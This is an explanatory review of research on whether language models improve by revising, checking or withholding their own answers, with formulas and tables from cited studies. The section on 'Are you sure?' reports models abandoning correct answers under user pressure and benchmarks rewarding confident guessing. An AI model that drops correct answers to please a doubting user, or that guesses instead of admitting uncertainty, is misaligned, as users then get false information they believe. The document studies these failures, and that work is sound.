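Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right. The check flags a share $d$ of the wrong answers and a share $f$ of the right ones, and the model replaces every flagged answer. The replacement is right with probability $r$ if the first answer was wrong and $s$ if it was right. In the second case, the model may give the same answer again.

Revision gains a right answer when the model flags a wrong one and finds the right replacement, which happens on a share $(1-p)\cdot d\cdot r$ of the questions. It loses one when the model flags a right answer and replaces it with a wrong one, which happens on a share $p\cdot f\cdot(1-s)$. The change in accuracy is therefore

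$$\Delta = (1-p)\cdot d\cdot r \;-\; p\cdot f\cdot(1-s).$$

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, use the same formula with different letters.

The earlier checker flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 60 of 100 first answers are right, it flags 24 wrong answers and 12 right ones. If $r$ is 0.25 and $s$ is 0.3, the model corrects 6 of the 24 wrong answers and makes 8.4 of the 12 right ones wrong, so accuracy falls by 2.4 percentage points.

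| What happens to the 36 flagged answers | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Accuracy among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model keeps them | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| The model withholds them | 48 | 16 | 36 | 75% |
| The model replaces them | 57.6 | 42.4 | 0 | 57.6% |

The same flags that raise accuracy to 75% when the model withholds answers do harm when it revises them. Withholding improves the accuracy of the remaining answers whenever the check flags wrong answers more often than right ones. Revision needs

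$$\frac{d}{f} > \frac{p\,(1-s)}{(1-p)\,r},$$

which is 4.2 in this example. The checker flags wrong answers only three times as often as right ones. To break even while still flagging 60% of the wrong answers, it could flag only about 14% of the right ones.

The value of $r$ matters most for facts that the model doesn't know. If a model rejects one wrong guess at an unknown birthday and guesses again, the second guess has a 1 in 364 chance of being right. Revision therefore rarely produces a correct answer in such cases, however good the check is, while withholding the answer still removes the false date.

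Replacing a flagged answer by sampling again is safer than the revision in the table. Suppose a model answers Sugeno half of the time. The new answer is right half of the time whatever the first one was, so $r$ and $s$ are both 0.5, and flags as good as those in the example would raise accuracy on this question by 10 points. In general, if each attempt has a chance $q$ of being right, the gain is $q(1-q)(d-f)$, which is never negative if the model flags wrong answers to that question at least as often as right ones. However, models are poor at telling their right answers to the same question from their wrong ones, so $d-f$ is likely to be small. Revision does harm when the prompt pushes the model away from a right answer that it would probably have given again.

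Revising repeatedly doesn't necessarily help. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes each round by two rates, the chance $k$ that the model keeps a right answer and the chance $c$ that it corrects a wrong one. If accuracy is $a$ before a round, it is $ak + (1-a)c$ afterwards. With constant rates, accuracy approaches

$$a^* = \frac{c}{1-k+c}.$$

In the example, $k$ is 0.86 and $c$ is 0.15, so accuracy approaches about 52%. With these rates, a model that started at 60% would get worse, while one that started at 40% would improve. Two studies can therefore disagree about whether revision helps even if their models are equally good at checking and correcting.

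### Trials of revision without outside help

In 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* reported that models did not improve their reasoning by reviewing their own answers without outside feedback. It recommended comparing revision with methods that use several responses, such as majority voting, because revision also takes extra computation.

Some of the more favorable early results depended on knowing the right answers, which a user wouldn't. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, recount the criticism that experimenters had used those answers to guide revision. If an experimenter lets the model revise only its wrong answers, $d$ is 1 and $f$ is 0, so revision can't make a right answer wrong. In the example above, accuracy would rise by 10 points instead of falling by 2.4.

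Telling a model that it was wrong can also give away the answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) told small models that their previous answer was incorrect and asked again for a final answer. The gains were small and inconsistent, and some came from the question format, since a model that learns its first choice was wrong on a two-option question only has to pick the other option.

Stav and colleagues tested newer models without such hints. Their test closest to factual recall used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that require both knowledge and reasoning. Each model answered, criticised its answer, and wrote a revised one. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.

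| Model | Right before | Right after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 9.5% | 12.5% | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 20.0% | 63% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5% | 23.5% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 27% | 16% |

All five models improved, but only the gains for DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were statistically significant. Four of the five lost more than half of their right answers, but still improved overall because they had few right answers to begin with.

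Gains from such a low starting point are weak evidence that a model can recognise its mistakes. On questions with five options, a model that always switched to a random different option would raise its accuracy from 10% to 22.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept far more of its right answers, but if it continued to correct wrong answers and abandon right ones at the same rates, further rounds would raise its accuracy only to about 37%.

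The models did much better on logic puzzles that asked for values satisfying a list of conditions. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. A model can check each condition directly, which takes less computation than finding the values. Across varied reasoning tasks, Stav and colleagues also found larger gains where other models rated the answers as easier to verify.

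A model's criticism of its own answer can be wrong even on problems it can rework. *MatSciBench* (2025) tested five models on materials-science problems, without extended reasoning, and found that revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the main cause was that the model found a fault that wasn't there. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, as expected from the formula, because the models had more right answers to lose on the easy questions.

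### Corrections that only change the format

In some apparent corrections, the model's answer hasn't changed. Programs usually grade these tests by extracting the final answer from the model's text. If the model reaches its length limit before stating its first answer, the program marks the response wrong. If the model then states the answer it had already reached, the program counts this as a correction.

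Chen and colleagues separated revisions that changed whether an answer was readable from revisions that replaced one readable answer with another. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Gemma-4-12B, mainly on maths and on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. Where many answers were unreadable, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes between readable answers did. On one task, revision seemed to lower a model's accuracy when the prompts often led it to run out of space, but seemed to raise the same model's accuracy with repaired prompts.

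The researchers then forced the models to state a readable answer from reasoning they had already written. This removed a median of 71% of the part of revision's total effect that did not come from changes between readable answers. In five tests on two much larger models, revision appeared to raise accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but changes between readable answers had no net effect. Chen and colleagues caution that these five tests had less statistical power.

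They also considered whether a model could do better by revising only the answers in which it had low confidence. The smallest models changed their answers often, but their confidence was a poor guide to which ones were wrong. The larger models' confidence was a better guide, but they changed so few answers that there was little to gain. Only one combination of model and task looked even slightly promising.

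Short factual answers should be easier to extract than the result of a long calculation, so this problem is probably smaller for questions like the one about the Rosenblatt Award. It still matters for multiple-choice knowledge tests, where a model may write a paragraph without naming an option.

### Asking "Are you sure?"

Users often ask a model whether it is sure, but this isn't a neutral check because the question suggests that they have doubts. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) reports that models challenged this way in *Are You Sure?* (2023) frequently changed their answers and often became less accurate.

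Saadat and Nemzer asked four newer models 200 reasoning and maths questions, then challenged their answers with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" Some models abandoned correct answers while others kept them, and initial accuracy alone didn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may be partly responsible, since people may prefer an apology and a new answer to a defence of the original one.

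Pressure of this kind is likely to make a model give up both right and wrong answers more often. If it raised $d$ from 0.6 to 0.9 and $f$ from 0.2 to 0.3 in the earlier example, the loss from revision would grow from 2.4 to 3.6 points, because the model would change more answers while the check still flagged wrong answers only three times as often as right ones.

How readily a model changes its answer also seems to depend on the subject. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' answers to MMLU questions with plausible arguments for wrong options. The models changed their answers more often on questions about moral disputes, security studies and professional law than on questions about mathematics, possibly because a model can redo a calculation but can't derive a legal rule it only half remembers. These arguments put more pressure on a model than a simple self-check would, though, so the results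 don't show how often it would change its answers without them.

A prompt like the one for P(True) avoids some of this pressure, because it doesn't suggest that anyone objects to the answer.

### Checking a long answer one claim at a time

In a biography or a list, a model can make a mistake early and then write more false claims that fit it. Kalai and colleagues include this "snowballing" in their 2025 review of possible causes of hallucination, citing Zhang and others (2023). If the model rereads the whole text when it checks one of these claims, it may find the claim convincing because the surrounding sentences agree with it.

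*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method in which a model writes a draft, turns its claims into short questions, answers them, and uses the answers to revise the draft. If the draft lists Hinton among the winners of the Rosenblatt Award, one question might be who won the award in 2010. The paper reports that models answered the short questions more accurately than the original request. Answering them without access to the draft also helped, because the models were then less likely to repeat its false claims.

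This is good evidence that a model can know more than its long answers suggest. It is weaker evidence that verifying a fact is easier than generating it, because a model that answers "Who won the award in 2010?" is generating a name again, this time in a short answer. The check works by finding disagreements between the two answers, so it misses any false claim that the model repeats.

Precision, the share of stated claims that are true, also doesn't show how many true claims the check removes. Suppose a biography contains 30 true claims and 20 false ones. If the earlier checker deletes every claim it flags, 24 true claims and 8 false ones remain. Precision rises from 60% to 75%, but the biography shrinks from 50 claims to 32 and loses six true ones. A reader may well prefer the shorter version, since most of the biography is still there, but someone who asked a single question would get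 no answer if the checker flagged it.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of revision, with and without outside tools such as search. It uses models from 2025 and earlier and about 100 questions from each question set. The table shows average accuracy on GPQA and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts.

| Method | Outside tools | HotpotQA | GPQA |
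|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | No | 80.8% | 18.6% |
| Reasoning step by step, with no check | No | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| Chain-of-verification | No | 83.0% | 37.4% |
| Self-Refine | No | 85.5% | 40.7% |
| Reflexion | No | 69.5% | 19.3% |
| Reflexion | Yes | 88.0% | 26.9% |
| RARR | Yes | 85.5% | 36.8% |

On HotpotQA, chain-of-verification improved results no more than step-by-step reasoning without checks did, so its gain may have come from the extra reasoning. Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its answer, gained about 5 points.

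The two versions of Reflexion offer the most direct comparison of revision with and without tools. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 11 points without tools and rose by 7 points with them. Tie and colleagues point out that Reflexion's designers meant it to use tools, and that weaker models tend to get stuck on wrong answers without them. The 18-point difference therefore probably overstates how much retrieval would add to a method designed to work without it. Self-Refine without tools did as well on HotpotQA as RARR, which uses them.

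These results don't establish how well models correct facts from memory. HotpotQA normally supplies passages to read, and the high accuracy of ordinary answers suggests that the models may have seen them. The large gains on GPQA are also suspicious. Ordinary answers scored only 18.6% on its four-option questions, where random guessing would score 25%. Unreadable answers could explain this low score, and some methods may have gained mainly by getting the models to state an option clearly.

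### Withholding answers that disagree

The clearest recent test of withholding answers comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the 2025 paper on why models hallucinate. Four leading models from 2025 each answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, the model gave its first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The models ran on default settings, and their modest accuracy suggests they were not searching the web.

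The table shows results per 100 questions. The numbers of wrong answers, and the accuracy among answers given, are calculated from rounded scores.

| Model | Right and wrong before | Right and wrong after | Accuracy among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 and 28 | 61 and 9 | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49 and 44 | 42 and 14 | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49 and 47 | 36 and 15 | 51% → 71% |
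| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 and 30 | 34 and 20 | 55% → 63% |

For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers and a seventh of the right ones, slightly better than the hypothetical checker in the earlier example. It removed a third of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers. That model declined about a third of the questions even without the check, so it had probably avoided many of the errors that are easiest to catch.

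This is a self-check only in a loose sense, because the model judges whether two answers agree rather than whether either is true. Even after the check, GPT-5 was wrong on 14% of all questions. Most of these errors presumably appeared in both answers.

Kalai and colleagues also tested the models with instructions never to abstain. Each model again produced two answers, but now had to choose the better one. This raised accuracy by only one or two points over picking at random. With two answers per question, these models could catch a large share of their errors but could seldom correct them.

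When both answers are wrong but different, the disagreement is enough to justify abstaining, but neither answer is worth choosing.

### How scoring rewards guessing

The check lowered the number of right answers for all four models, so their accuracy fell even though they made far fewer errors. A developer who selected models by accuracy alone would have rejected the check.

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues showed why this happens under any scoring system that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

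Accuracy alone can be misleading, as the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA show. The o4-mini model was right on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on only 20.8%, because it declined to answer the rest. Although o4-mini had higher accuracy, it gave more than three times as many false answers.

GPT-5-mini also mostly declined questions it would have answered wrongly. When instructed to answer everything, it gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions. About 9% of these additional answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when it could decline.

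To make abstaining worthwhile, Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers that depends on a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If a model has a chance $c$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The table shows the expected score for answering at different levels of confidence.

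| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | 30% confident | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

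Of the earlier checker's 36 flagged answers, 12 are right, so each has a one-in-three chance of being right. By the same rule, a user should want these answers withheld if the user's threshold is above one-third, which means that a false answer does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. How much harm a false answer does depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

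They recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. In the 2026 experiment, this helped even without the consistency check. With a penalty of 1, stating the penalty raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22. The check alone raised it by about as much. With the penalty stated, adding the check raised the scores of all four models at every penalty tested.

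The models still guessed too often when the penalty for errors was high. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models averaged below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.
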